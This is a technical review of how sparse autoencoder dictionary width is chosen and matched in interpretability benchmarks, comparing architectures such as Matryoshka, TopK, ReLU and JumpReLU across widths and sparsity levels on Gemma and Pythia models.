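Karvonen and colleagues ran the SAEBench metrics on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k, 65k, 131k and 1M latents. They used layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Lieberum and colleagues' inventory lists all four widths only for the middle layer of each model.

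Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability improved consistently with width in both models. Absorption, SCR and TPP got worse as width increased. Unlearning scores depended more on layer than on width, and were near zero for every dictionary at layers 19 and 31.

These results largely agree with those from the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves, and extend them to a larger model, more layers and much wider dictionaries. The plots show scores against L0 with a separate line for each width, so readers can compare widths at similar sparsity. The released SAEs also share an architecture, so differences in design cannot explain the results.

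Training length remains a problem, because the 1M SAEs were trained on four times as many tokens as the 16k ones. In the trial release, Karvonen and colleagues saw absorption and average scores rise during training, so longer training could explain part of the gain in interpretability and part of the extra absorption at 1M. It explains the falling SCR and TPP scores less well, because longer training should have raised them.

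The widest SAEs were trained on more tokens but had less training per latent. At an L0 of 50, the average latent in a 16k dictionary activates about 12 million times over 4 billion tokens, while the average latent in a 1M dictionary activates only about 760,000 times over 16 billion tokens. Some of the decline in SCR and TPP could come from poorly trained latents, although SCR also fell in most of the designs that Karvonen and colleagues trained at smaller widths.

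### Absorption at 16k and 65k

The first measurements of absorption also came from Gemma Scope. In their 2024 spelling study, Chanin and colleagues tested the 16k and 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Their metric, an older and stricter one than SAEBench's, works as follows:

1. Find the main latents for a first letter, such as S.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent although a linear classifier trained on the model's activations detects the letter correctly.
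3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's spelling answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most important latent points slightly in the letter's direction and leads the next latent by a wide margin.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the linear classifier gets right. Chanin and colleagues plotted this rate against L0 for layers 0 to 17. It was higher in the 65k SAEs than in the 16k ones, and higher at low L0 than at high L0. They saw no clear pattern by layer. They left out later layers because the model has moved the spelling information to another token by then, so the causal test in step 3 no longer works.

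Because width and sparsity both affect the absorption rate, comparing a 65k SAE at an L0 of 20 with a 16k SAE at an L0 of 100 would exaggerate the effect of width, and swapping the two L0 values could hide it. The 65k SAEs were also trained on twice as many tokens. This can't fully explain their higher absorption, because absorption also rises with width in SAEBench's own suite, where every SAE was trained on the same tokens.

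Chanin and colleagues think the absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. If wide dictionaries spread the direction over more latents, the metric misses more of their absorption, and the true gap between the 16k and 65k dictionaries could be larger than the measured one.

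L0 also changes the kind of mistakes a latent makes. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many correct ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true. F1, which balances the two kinds of mistake, was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 also differed between letters.

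Chanin and colleagues then tried to change the letter that the model output by switching off the latent for the true letter and activating the one for another letter. This worked better with 16k dictionaries than with 65k ones, and best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on the definition of absorption. But the released SAEs rarely allow an exact match on L0. For example, the closer look at layer 7 compared a 16k SAE with an L0 of 137 and a 65k SAE with an L0 of 107.

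### Probing by layer and width

The evidence on probing is less consistent. In the trial release, wider dictionaries probed worse in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but not consistently in later ones, in a comparison running from layer 5 to layer 19. Karvonen and colleagues, who reported this result in a December 2024 post, suggest that the change may occur because later layers have more abstract features.

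They do not say which SAEs produced this result. The post covers both Gemma Scope, with up to 1M latents, and their own ReLU and TopK SAEs, with up to 65k. If they used Gemma Scope, training length varied along with width. If they used their own SAEs, the result applies only to a smaller range of widths and an early version of the suite, in which the ReLU SAEs had many dead latents.

Karvonen and colleagues' later evaluation of Gemma Scope doesn't settle the question. They list as one of the paper's "scaling trends" that probing scores "increase at later layers", which could mean that later layers have higher scores or that scores rise with width in those layers.

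In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on one layer. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and trained probes on Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset. Each probe used the activations of $k$ latents on the last token of the text, and they tested a range of $k$ values. Averaged over the datasets, width was "relatively unimportant", while a higher L0 and a larger $k$ both improved the probes.

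This doesn't contradict the early-layer result. Layer 20 is near the middle of the 9B model, and an average over 113 datasets can hide gains on some and losses on others. The results also depend on how many latents the probe uses. SAEBench's main probing score uses a single latent, so splitting a concept across several latents lowers it. Kantamneni and colleagues settled on $k$ values of 16 and 128 for their later experiments, which are large enough to include every latent of a concept that has split into a dozen.

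For those experiments they used dictionaries with 16k, 131k and 1M latents and took the SAE with the highest L0 at each width. This was a sensible way to give SAEs the best chance against ordinary probes, and the SAE probes still gave no consistent advantage. However, the highest available L0 can differ between widths, so this selection is not suited to measuring the effect of width.

To test how probes cope with altered text, such as translations, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAE with a width of 131k and an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were already available online.

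### How much L0 can change a width result

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, ran the same width experiment on two selections of SAEs from Gemma Scope to find how many latents noticeably affect the model's output. They used gradients to estimate the influence of each latent at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and counted those above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the latents in the 16k dictionary (328) passed, and kept it fixed for the wider dictionaries.

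With the default SAEs, the count rose from 328 to 28,801. With SAEs chosen to have the same L0 at every width, it rose only to 1,427:

| Width | Influential latents at matched L0 |
|---|---|
| 16k | 328 |
| 32k | 240 |
| 65k | 171 |
| 131k | 532 |
| 262k | 488 |
| 524k | 763 |
| 1M | 1,427 |

As width grows 64-fold, the number of influential latents appears to grow 88-fold with one selection of SAEs and 4.4-fold with the other. Sarkar and Deka attribute the difference to L0, which they say rises with width in the default SAEs. They do not report the L0 of each SAE, and an increase large enough to explain a twentyfold difference would be surprising because the defaults are supposed to have an L0 near 100. Still, the choice of SAE at each width clearly changed the result far more than the width did.

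Sarkar and Deka's account of the 65k dictionary is harder to accept. They write in a figure caption that the default series dips at 65k and that a higher L0 at that width exaggerates the dip, which would mean that matching L0 shrinks it. But the default counts listed in the text (328, 407, 731, 4,516, 13,960 and 28,801) never fall. The dip appears in the matched series, where the count drops to 171. They suggest that feature splitting causes the dip by dividing one influential latent into two that each miss the threshold, but they had not saved the decoder directions needed to test this properly.

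### Differences in training, text and dead latents

The problems grow when a comparison combines SAEs from different sources. In the December 2024 post, Karvonen and colleagues themselves call a comparison of Gemma Scope with their own SAEs "not apples to apples", because of differences in training data, number of tokens, context length and other variables. Their final suite differs from Gemma Scope in similar ways:

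| | Gemma Scope | SAEBench suite |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's training text | The Pile |
| Tokens at 16k | 4 billion | 500 million |
| Tokens at 65k | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0003 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 2,048 |

The difference between the 4k score from one collection and the 1M score from the other would therefore reflect much more than width. The gap in training data can be even larger. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates Gemma Scope SAEs alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. At widths from 16k to 524k, the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 80 to 160 times as many tokens.

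The choice of training text can favor one collection of SAEs on particular tasks. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of The Pile and found the worst performance on Europarl, which contains European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspect that this is because the training text was mostly English. SAEBench uses Europarl for its language-identification probes, so SAEs trained on The Pile may have an advantage there unrelated to their width or design.

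Dead latents are hard to count in the widest dictionaries. In the matched-L0 SAEs, Sarkar and Deka found that 97.5% of latents fired more than once per 10,000 tokens at a width of 16k, but only 24% did at 1M. The other 76% aren't necessarily dead, because with 1M latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires only about once per 10,500 tokens.

The cutoff is more informative for narrower dictionaries. Sarkar and Deka also measured two TopK SAEs released by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. One has 131k latents and was made for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other has 65k and was made for Pythia-410M. In both, the average latent should fire at least once per 2,048 tokens, well above the cutoff. In the Llama SAE 93.5% of latents passed, but in the Pythia SAE only 42% did. The Llama SAE therefore has twice as many latents as the Pythia SAE, but about 4.5 times as many that pass the cutoff.

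## How published comparisons set the width

Recent comparisons of SAE designs usually give every design the same nominal width. They vary more in what else they hold fixed, and designs with the same width can still differ greatly in parameters, training compute and usable latents. Eight of fourteen comparisons from 2024 to 2026 test the designs at more than one width.

### From equal compute to equal width

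*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2024), which introduced one of the first redesigns, matched training compute instead of width. It gave the ReLU baseline 50% more latents than the Gated SAE. The Gated loss has an extra term that runs the decoder a second time. If one pass through the encoder or decoder takes one unit of compute, a training step takes two units for a ReLU SAE and three for a Gated SAE of the same width. Making the ReLU SAE 50% wider brings it to three units as well.

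This allowance probably favors the baseline. Much of the training time goes to running the language model or reading saved activations, so a Gated SAE takes far less than 50% longer to train in practice. Extra latents also improve loss recovered, the paper's main metric. The allowance would hurt the baseline on a score that worsens with width, such as absorption.

TopK followed in June 2024 and JumpReLU in July. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most work on improving SAEs has relied on this kind of test.

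The choice between equal width and equal compute became explicit in October 2024, when Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split the dictionary among several small TopK SAEs called experts. A router sends each activation to one expert, so the other experts cost almost nothing on that activation. They compared this Switch SAE with a TopK SAE of 24,576 latents in two ways:

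- At equal compute, each expert has 24,576 latents. With eight experts, the Switch SAE has 196,608 latents in total.
- At equal width, 16 to 128 experts share 24,576 latents, and the Switch SAE needs roughly 16 to 128 times less compute per activation.

The Switch SAE beats TopK at equal compute but loses to it at equal width. The abstract reports the equal-compute result, which is reasonable for a design meant to save compute, but readers interested in dictionary quality at a given size need the equal-width result.

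BatchTopK appeared in December 2024, and the Matryoshka paper and the full version of SAEBench followed in March 2025. SAEBench's public baselines make it much easier to match width.

### What each kind of matching leaves free

An ordinary SAE with $m$ latents and $d$-dimensional activations has about $2dm$ parameters, because each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. A Gated SAE adds only $2m$ parameters, because its two computations share weights. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests a Matching Pursuit SAE, which has no separate encoder. It picks latents one at a time by comparing the decoder directions with the part of the activation not yet explained. With 4,096 latents and 768 dimensions, it has about 3.1 million parameters, while a TopK SAE of the same width has 6.3 million.

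SAEs of equal width can also differ in how many latents each activation can use. In a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents and 128 experts, each activation can use only the 192 latents of one expert. At an L0 of 128, the highest that Mudide and colleagues tested, two-thirds of that expert's latents would be active.

Matching parameter counts would give the Matching Pursuit SAE twice as many latents as the TopK SAE. For Gated and Switch SAEs, it would be nearly the same as matching width and would still leave a difference in compute.

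Comparisons that match compute can use different dictionary widths. The widths differ by a factor of 1.5 in the Gated comparison and up to 8 in the Switch one. These factors depend on how the authors count operations, and better code can change the actual compute required without changing the design.

**Training tokens.** Training on equal numbers of tokens gives each design the same data, but some designs learn faster than others. In the trial release of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that TopK needed fewer tokens than ReLU to reach a given interpretability score. A short training run can therefore favor a different design than a long one. *Shaped SAEs* trained its own SAEs on 28.7 million tokens and partly addresses this by using two versions of each TopK baseline, one from about 30 million tokens into training and one from the end.

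**Alive width** is hard to match because nobody knows it until training ends. Counting dead latents can understate wasted capacity, since live latents may be near-copies of each other. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports both dead and duplicated latents for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The table shows its results at a width of 3,072 and an L0 of about 32.

| Design | Dead latents | Duplicated latents | Usable share | Explained variance |
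|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 247 | 92% | 0.84 |
| TopK | 0 | 15 | 100% | 0.90 |
| BatchTopK | 0 | 13 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Matryoshka | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0 | 874 | 72% | 0.96 |

These SAEs have the same nominal width and almost the same alive width, but the Matching Pursuit SAE has only about 2,200 usable latents. It also has the best reconstruction, so the lost capacity would not show up in that score. Switch SAEs have a milder form of the problem. In the equal-width comparison, Mudide and colleagues found that 5–10% of Switch SAE latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none in TopK.

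Firing rates also help estimate the number of live latents, because they add up to L0 across all latents. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) proposes a variant of BatchTopK whose latents fire much more often than BatchTopK's and show less absorption. If the two SAEs have the same L0, the variant must either spread its activity more evenly or have fewer live latents. Fewer live latents could by themselves reduce absorption, as a narrower dictionary does.

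### Fourteen comparisons

A comparison of eight designs in Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, shows how much work remains after matching width. The study, from November 2026, uses OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Cao and colleagues wanted to know which SAE's latents best reveal illegal moves. All eight SAEs have 8,192 latents, 16 times the dimension of the activations, but with each design's default settings their L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808. They reduced this range in three steps:

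1. For each design, they found the settings with the best average score on four metrics, including reconstruction and how well latents match the state of the board.
2. They averaged the L0 values of the eight winners, which gave a target of 219.
3. For each design, they took the available SAE with an L0 closest to the target, whatever its score.

The final L0 values run from 184 to 260, so the largest is 1.42 times the smallest instead of 56 times. Gated performed best. However, five of the SAEs are public releases trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones. They standardize the illegal-move score separately for each SAE, which removes a simple difference in scale but not any effect of the rescaling on what the SAE learned. They state both limitations and also say that only half of the 516 SAEs in their search had 8,192 latents, so a comparison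 at another width may need little new training.

Two other papers differ in how closely they match widths. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares families of public SAEs across language models. Their expansion factors range from 4.6 for Gemma-2-9B to 32 for GPT-2 Small, so the main comparison varies the model, the design and the relative width together. A controlled comparison on one layer of Gemma-2-2B nearly matches the widths, with 18,432 latents in two of the SAEs and 16,384 in the third. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares SAEs trained on activations averaged over a conversation turn with SAEs trained on single tokens. All of these SAEs have 32,768 latents.

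The table lists these comparisons and others from earlier sections. "Main" marks the width used for a paper's principal results, if there is clearly one such width.

| Comparison | Year | Widths | Same width for all designs? | Also matched or reported | Remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 2024 | ReLU has 1.5 times the Gated width | No | Training compute; range of L0 | Width |
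| Mudide and colleagues | 2024 | 24,576; up to 196,608 for Switch | In one of two comparisons | L0 from 8 to 128; tokens | Width or compute |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 2025 | 4k, 16k, 65k (main) | Yes | Tokens and their order; L0 targets | L0 in designs with a penalty; compute |
| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | 2026 | 4k, 16k, 65k | Yes | Uses the SAEBench suite | Same as SAEBench |
| Chanin, synthetic tests | 2026 | 4,096 | Yes | Seven L0 levels | Parameters and compute |
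| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 2026 | 4,096 | Yes | L0, samples; five seeds; dead latents reported | Parameters and compute |
| Klotz and colleagues | 2026 | Six, from 128 to 4,096 | Yes | K of 32, except JumpReLU | L0 of JumpReLU |
| Yin and colleagues | 2026 | 4k, 16k, 65k on Pythia-160M | Yes | L0 within 1%; alive latents reported | Extra fine-tuning for the new design |
| *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* | 2026 | 32,768 | Yes, in total | K of 128 | Training samples; learning rate |
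| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | 2026 | 16,384 to 32,768 | Nearly, in the controlled comparison | Model and layer, in the controlled comparison | Source of the SAEs |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 2026 | 16k (main), 32k | Yes | L0 and tokens for TopK | Tokens for Gemma Scope |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 2026 | 16k, 65k | Yes | 50 million tokens; L0 targets; five seeds | L0 of the highlighted scores |
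| *Beyond SAEs* | 2026 | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | Yes | L0 bands; dead and duplicated latents reported | Usable width |
| Cao and colleagues | 2026 | 8,192 | Yes | L0 within a factor of 1.42 | Training data; input scaling |

These papers aren't a random sample, but unmatched nominal width is not the main problem in most of them. Comparisons with public baselines are weaker. *Shaped SAEs* pairs each of its SAEs with the Gemma Scope SAE of the same width and nearest L0, but a 16k Gemma Scope SAE was trained on about 140 times as many tokens. The paper's only Matryoshka baseline has 32k latents, but the SAEBench suite includes Matryoshka SAEs of the matching 16k width for at least layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

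Even when a paper tests SAEs at matched settings, the way it presents the results can lead readers to compare unmatched ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* tests each design at several L0 levels but bolds the best score for each design and width, so a reader who compares only the bold scores may be comparing SAEs with different L0 values. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports one score per metric for each method, model and layer, so its results can't show how the gap between methods changes with L0 or width. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a penalty against splitting and absorption, reports SAEBench results at four K values from 60 to 120.

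Papers that compare SAEs at equal width still differ in which width they use. The main or only widths in the table range from 4,096 to 65,536 latents. The expansion factor, which is the width divided by the activation dimension, is 5.3 in SynthSAEBench (4,096 latents), 16 in the OthelloGPT study (8,192), and about 28 in SAEBench (65,536). A design that wins in two of these papers has passed two different tests, which is useful evidence, but if two papers disagree, the difference in width alone might explain it.

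### When one dictionary contains several

Comparisons at equal total width are especially hard to interpret for Matryoshka SAEs, because a wide one contains narrower dictionaries, called prefixes, that must each reconstruct the activation. *C²R* sets the prefixes to 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the total width, so a Matryoshka SAE with 65k latents contains dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A benchmark that searches the whole dictionary for the best latent can pick a general latent from the smallest prefix or a specific one from the last block. A plain 65k SAE has no such prefixes, but its designer could get general latents more simply by training a narrower SAE.

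An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a score measures how cleanly a latent represents a general concept, and higher is better.

| | 4k | 16k | 65k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At 65k latents, the Matryoshka SAE scores 0.18 higher than the plain SAE. But the best plain SAE, with 4k latents, scores 0.02 higher than the best Matryoshka SAE. The matched-width comparison shows that nesting helps someone who needs a 65k dictionary, but not that nesting produces better general latents than a plain SAE can. The fairer baseline for that claim is the plain SAE at its best width.

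The best-width comparison also has problems. The plain 4k SAE would probably reconstruct activations much worse than the Matryoshka SAE with 65k latents, and a user may want general latents and good reconstruction from the same dictionary. Picking a different plain SAE for each metric would compare one Matryoshka SAE with several plain ones. Choosing the best width also favors scores that are high by chance, so the width should be chosen using different training runs from those in the final comparison. Both designs should also choose from the same widths.

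For someone willing to use several dictionaries, a collection of plain SAEs may be a reasonable alternative to a Matryoshka SAE. Separate SAEs at the five sizes in the *C²R* example would have 124,928 latents in total, 1.9 times as many as the Matryoshka SAE, and would not provide a single combined reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE's advantage might then be that it fits several levels of detail into one dictionary, even if it learned nothing that the collection lacked.

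Prefixes set as fractions of the total width also change in size with it. At 16k latents, the smallest prefix in *C²R* would have 512 latents, a quarter as many as at 65k. A study that varies the width of Matryoshka SAEs therefore also changes the inner dictionaries unless it fixes their sizes.

The same question arises for other nested designs. One of the SAEs in the turn-averaged study uses its first 16,384 latents for averaged activations and all 32,768 for single tokens. It has the same total width as the separate turn-averaged SAE, but only half as many latents for averaged activations. Baselines from Gemma Scope 2 are also nested, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* points out, so a plain SAE with the same 262k latents differs from them in more than its activation function.

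### What the benchmarks advise

SAEBench's developers knew that width mattered, although their guide doesn't ask for several widths. Karvonen and colleagues announced in December 2024 that the trial suite already varied dictionary size, sparsity, training time and architecture. In the longer post on the SAEBench project page, they warned that metrics often vary with all of these and with the layer, and recommended checking that a result is not "an artifact of underlying variables such as sparsity". They said it was especially important to test several sparsities and layers. Their first example was the effect of width on probing.

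Karvonen and colleagues base the main results of their 2025 paper on 65k SAEs because, they explain, the differences between designs are clearer there than at smaller widths. This is a sensible way to find differences in noisy data. It also means the best-known ranking of SAE designs comes from the one of the three tested widths that separates them most.

SynthSAEBench is much more specific and recommends an SAE width of 4,096, a quarter of the number of features in its artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify this width by saying that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of features in the model. They generate activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so they can check an SAE's latents against the right answers. The most common features are active on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about 0.05%, with an average of 34 active at once.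 Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 hierarchies, in which a more specific feature can occur only with its parent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider hedging in such narrow SAEs a problem for SAE designs to solve, not a confound in their benchmark. They think a good design should recover clean features even when it has too few latents to represent them all.

This argument supports testing SAEs that are too narrow, but it doesn't justify the specific ratio of one latent for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A 65k SAE would then have one latent for every 15,000 features. The benchmark therefore matches the overlap expected in that case but has a far milder shortage of latents.

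One of its main scores also changes meaning with width. The score pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the similarity of their directions:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i \rvert$$

Here $m$ is the width, $N$ is the number of true features, and $w_j$ and $d_i$ are the unit directions of a latent and its paired feature. An SAE with 4,096 latents can get a perfect score by learning only the 4,096 most common features, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has to learn every true feature, including the rarest. The wider SAE could score lower even if it recovered the common features equally well, so MCC is better for comparing SAEs of the same width than SAEs of different widths.

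Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to keep L0 near its target. Matryoshka recovered features best, and still did when they changed the amount of overlap, the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchies. In all these tests, they varied the data and kept the SAE width at 4,096.

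Chanin already follows the recommendation, using the same width for the synthetic tests in the audit of SAEBench metrics. In those tests, the correlation between SCR and true SAE quality falls from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data change. A verdict on a metric can evidently depend on a single setting, and these tests do not vary width.

### The case for a standard width, and its price

Comparability is the best argument for a standard width. If everyone uses 16k latents, researchers can compare a new design with older ones without retraining the baselines. A standard also stops researchers from choosing whichever width makes their design look best.

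Using a single width also saves computing time. Karvonen and colleagues report that the full SAEBench evaluation of one 16k SAE takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card, after setup. At that rate, evaluating two designs at six sparsity levels takes about 22 hours at one width, and would take about 66 hours at three widths if every SAE took equally long. Both totals assume one training run per setting.

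Noise further increases the number of runs needed to compare designs at more than one width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEBench scores are too noisy to reveal small improvements without many repeated runs. Suppose scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each design gets $r$ runs at each width. The gap between two designs at one width then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$, and the change in that gap between two widths has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{4/r}$. Measuring the change as precisely as the gap takes twice as many runs per design at each width, and there are twice as many widths, so it takes four times as many runs in total. A researcher limited to ten runs may learn more from a precise result at one width than from imprecise results at two.

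Results measured at a standard dictionary width apply only to that width. Researchers also tune learning rates, penalties and Matryoshka prefixes to do well on the benchmark, so new designs may unintentionally become specialized for 4,096 or 65,536 latents. A fixed number of latents still gives different expansion factors in different models.

The extra compute also depends heavily on which width a study already uses. With the same number of tokens, SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents take about 1, 4 and 16 units of training compute. Adding 65k to a 16k study therefore multiplies its training compute by five, while adding 4k to a 65k study raises it by only about 6%. Compute is a weak reason to stay at a single width in SynthSAEBench, where training a 4,096-latent SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. Training five designs five times each at one sparsity level would take about eight hours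 at that width, and SAEs with half as many latents should take less time.

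## Whether an architecture's win survives at other widths

An architecture that wins at one dictionary width may win by less at another, tie, or lose. If it ties, the new design gives no benefit at that width, but it is the wrong choice only if it loses.

### Matryoshka's five metrics

The best-known result to test at other widths is Karvonen and colleagues' claim that Matryoshka SAEs score best on five of the eight SAEBench metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and single-latent probing. The claim is about 65k dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead, and 65k ReLU SAEs have the best probing scores of all. The probing win is also narrow. The paper includes it among the five, but the project page lists Matryoshka as best on the other four and only "near best" on probing.

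In March 2025, the team's paper reported similar trends at smaller widths, with clearer differences at 65k, while its project page said the gains might shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Both statements can be true if Matryoshka's lead shrinks on some metrics and disappears on others.

The trends with width suggest that Matryoshka's lead is smaller at 4k latents than at 65k on two of the five metrics. Its SCR score generally rises between those widths while most other designs' scores fall, so its lead over those designs must be smaller at 4k. Its lead on absorption is also smaller at 4k, because absorption worsens only slightly with width in Matryoshka SAEs and more in the others. The paper doesn't state the size of each gap, so we can't tell from its text whether any lead disappears at 4k.

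The SCR lead also depends on the language model, since Karvonen and colleagues did not find it on Pythia-160M. A shortage of latents probably does not explain the difference, because a 65k dictionary has an expansion factor of 85 in Pythia-160M and only 28 in Gemma-2-2B.

### How dead latents may have reversed a ranking

One SAEBench ranking reversed even though the nominal widths stayed the same. ReLU SAEs showed unusually little absorption in December 2024, but after retraining they showed the most of any architecture in March 2025. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the change to dead latents in the first set of SAEs.

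If they are right, the comparison matched nominal width but not alive width. Suppose a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both have 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40, but three-quarters of the ReLU latents are dead, leaving 4,096 live ones. The ReLU SAE then has fewer latents to spare for individual words such as "short", so fewer latents can absorb the "starts with S" direction. It would get a good absorption score for the same reason a 4k dictionary does, and a better training method that revived the dead latents would make absorption worse.

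Several other things changed between the two releases, however:

- The team replaced the training recipe for ReLU SAEs with a newer one from Anthropic, which could affect absorption in other ways.
- It standardized the training hyperparameters across designs.
- It replaced Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M as the smaller language model.
- It changed the absorption metric, which now also counts partial absorption.

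The new metric could have contributed to the reversal if absorption in ReLU SAEs is often partial. Scoring the old SAEs with the new metric would test this. One could test the effect of alive width by comparing the retrained ReLU SAEs with TopK SAEs that have the same number of live latents.

### Four architectures at 16k and 65k

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for several SAE designs at two widths. To measure how much training data SAEs need, the researchers trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of web text and evaluated them with the SAEBench metrics.

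The table uses their layer 12 Gemma-2-2B SAEs, which were trained on 500 million tokens. Each cell gives the score at width 16k, then at 65k. Three of the designs have an L0 of 80 to 83 at both widths, while the L0 of the ReLU SAEs rises from 84 to 107. The absorption row gives one minus the absorption score, so higher is better in every row.

| Metric | ReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka | Order |
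|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.726 → 0.482 | 0.907 → 0.750 | 0.865 → 0.729 | 0.993 → 0.980 | Holds |
| SCR | 0.207 → 0.146 | 0.354 → 0.261 | 0.325 → 0.255 | 0.459 → 0.433 | Holds |
| TPP | 0.010 → 0.007 | 0.039 → 0.019 | 0.045 → 0.022 | 0.130 → 0.091 | Holds |
| Loss recovered | 0.964 → 0.979 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.987 → 0.990 | 0.985 → 0.987 | Holds |
| Probing, k = 1 | 0.806 → 0.776 | 0.765 → 0.731 | 0.748 → 0.718 | 0.806 → 0.782 | Holds, but a tie for first is broken |
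| RAVEL | 0.484 → 0.573 | 0.573 → 0.584 | 0.572 → 0.582 | 0.560 → 0.607 | Matryoshka goes from third to first |
| Automated interpretability | 0.849 → 0.844 | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.849 → 0.820 | Matryoshka goes from joint first to third |
| Unlearning | 0.041 → 0.030 | 0.065 → 0.168 | 0.090 → 0.133 | 0.034 → 0.062 | First and second swap, as do third and fourth |

At 65k, Matryoshka wins exactly the five metrics in the SAEBench headline, even though these SAEs were trained on different text. At 16k, it wins only three of the eight metrics outright (absorption, SCR and TPP). It ties with ReLU on probing and automated interpretability, and comes third on RAVEL.

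Matryoshka's SCR lead over BatchTopK grows from 0.105 to 0.172 as width increases, because Matryoshka's score falls slightly while BatchTopK's falls more. In the SAEBench suite, Matryoshka's SCR score generally rose with width. In this comparison, the inner dictionaries also grow with the total width.

At an L0 of about 160, Matryoshka again leads on absorption, SCR and TPP at both widths, and here it also leads on automated interpretability. The RAVEL winner changes from BatchTopK at 16k to JumpReLU at 65k. The order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU also reverses on SCR, TPP and probing. Unlearning is the least stable metric, and JumpReLU's score on it rises from 0.019 to 0.308.

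At an L0 of 160, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on the absorption score is 0.063 at a width of 65k but only 0.003 at 16k. Both 16k SAEs score above 0.97 out of 1, so there is little absorption left to prevent.

The second is ReLU's deficit to BatchTopK on RAVEL. At an L0 of about 80, it falls from 0.089 at a width of 16k to 0.011 at 65k. The rise in ReLU's L0 can't account for all of the drop, because a 16k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 163 reaches only 0.521, compared with 0.573 for the 65k SAE. The deficit shrinks even more in the SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens.

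Whether a gap has shrunk can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. At an L0 of 80, Matryoshka's TPP lead over BatchTopK falls from 0.091 to 0.072, but the ratio of their scores rises from 3.3 to 4.8. If the two architectures switch order, both measures show it.

The Pythia-160M results are harder to compare across widths because L0 is not matched. BatchTopK SAEs trained with K = 80 have a measured L0 of 125 at 16k and 268 at 65k. Within each width, though, BatchTopK and Matryoshka have similar L0 values. At that K, Matryoshka's absorption lead grows from 0.067 at 16k to 0.168 at 65k, much as in Gemma. As in SAEBench, Matryoshka does not lead on SCR, and JumpReLU scores higher at both widths and both sparsity targets. All the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SCR scores are negative, which means that switching off the chosen latents made the classifier worse.

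### Seven methods at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16

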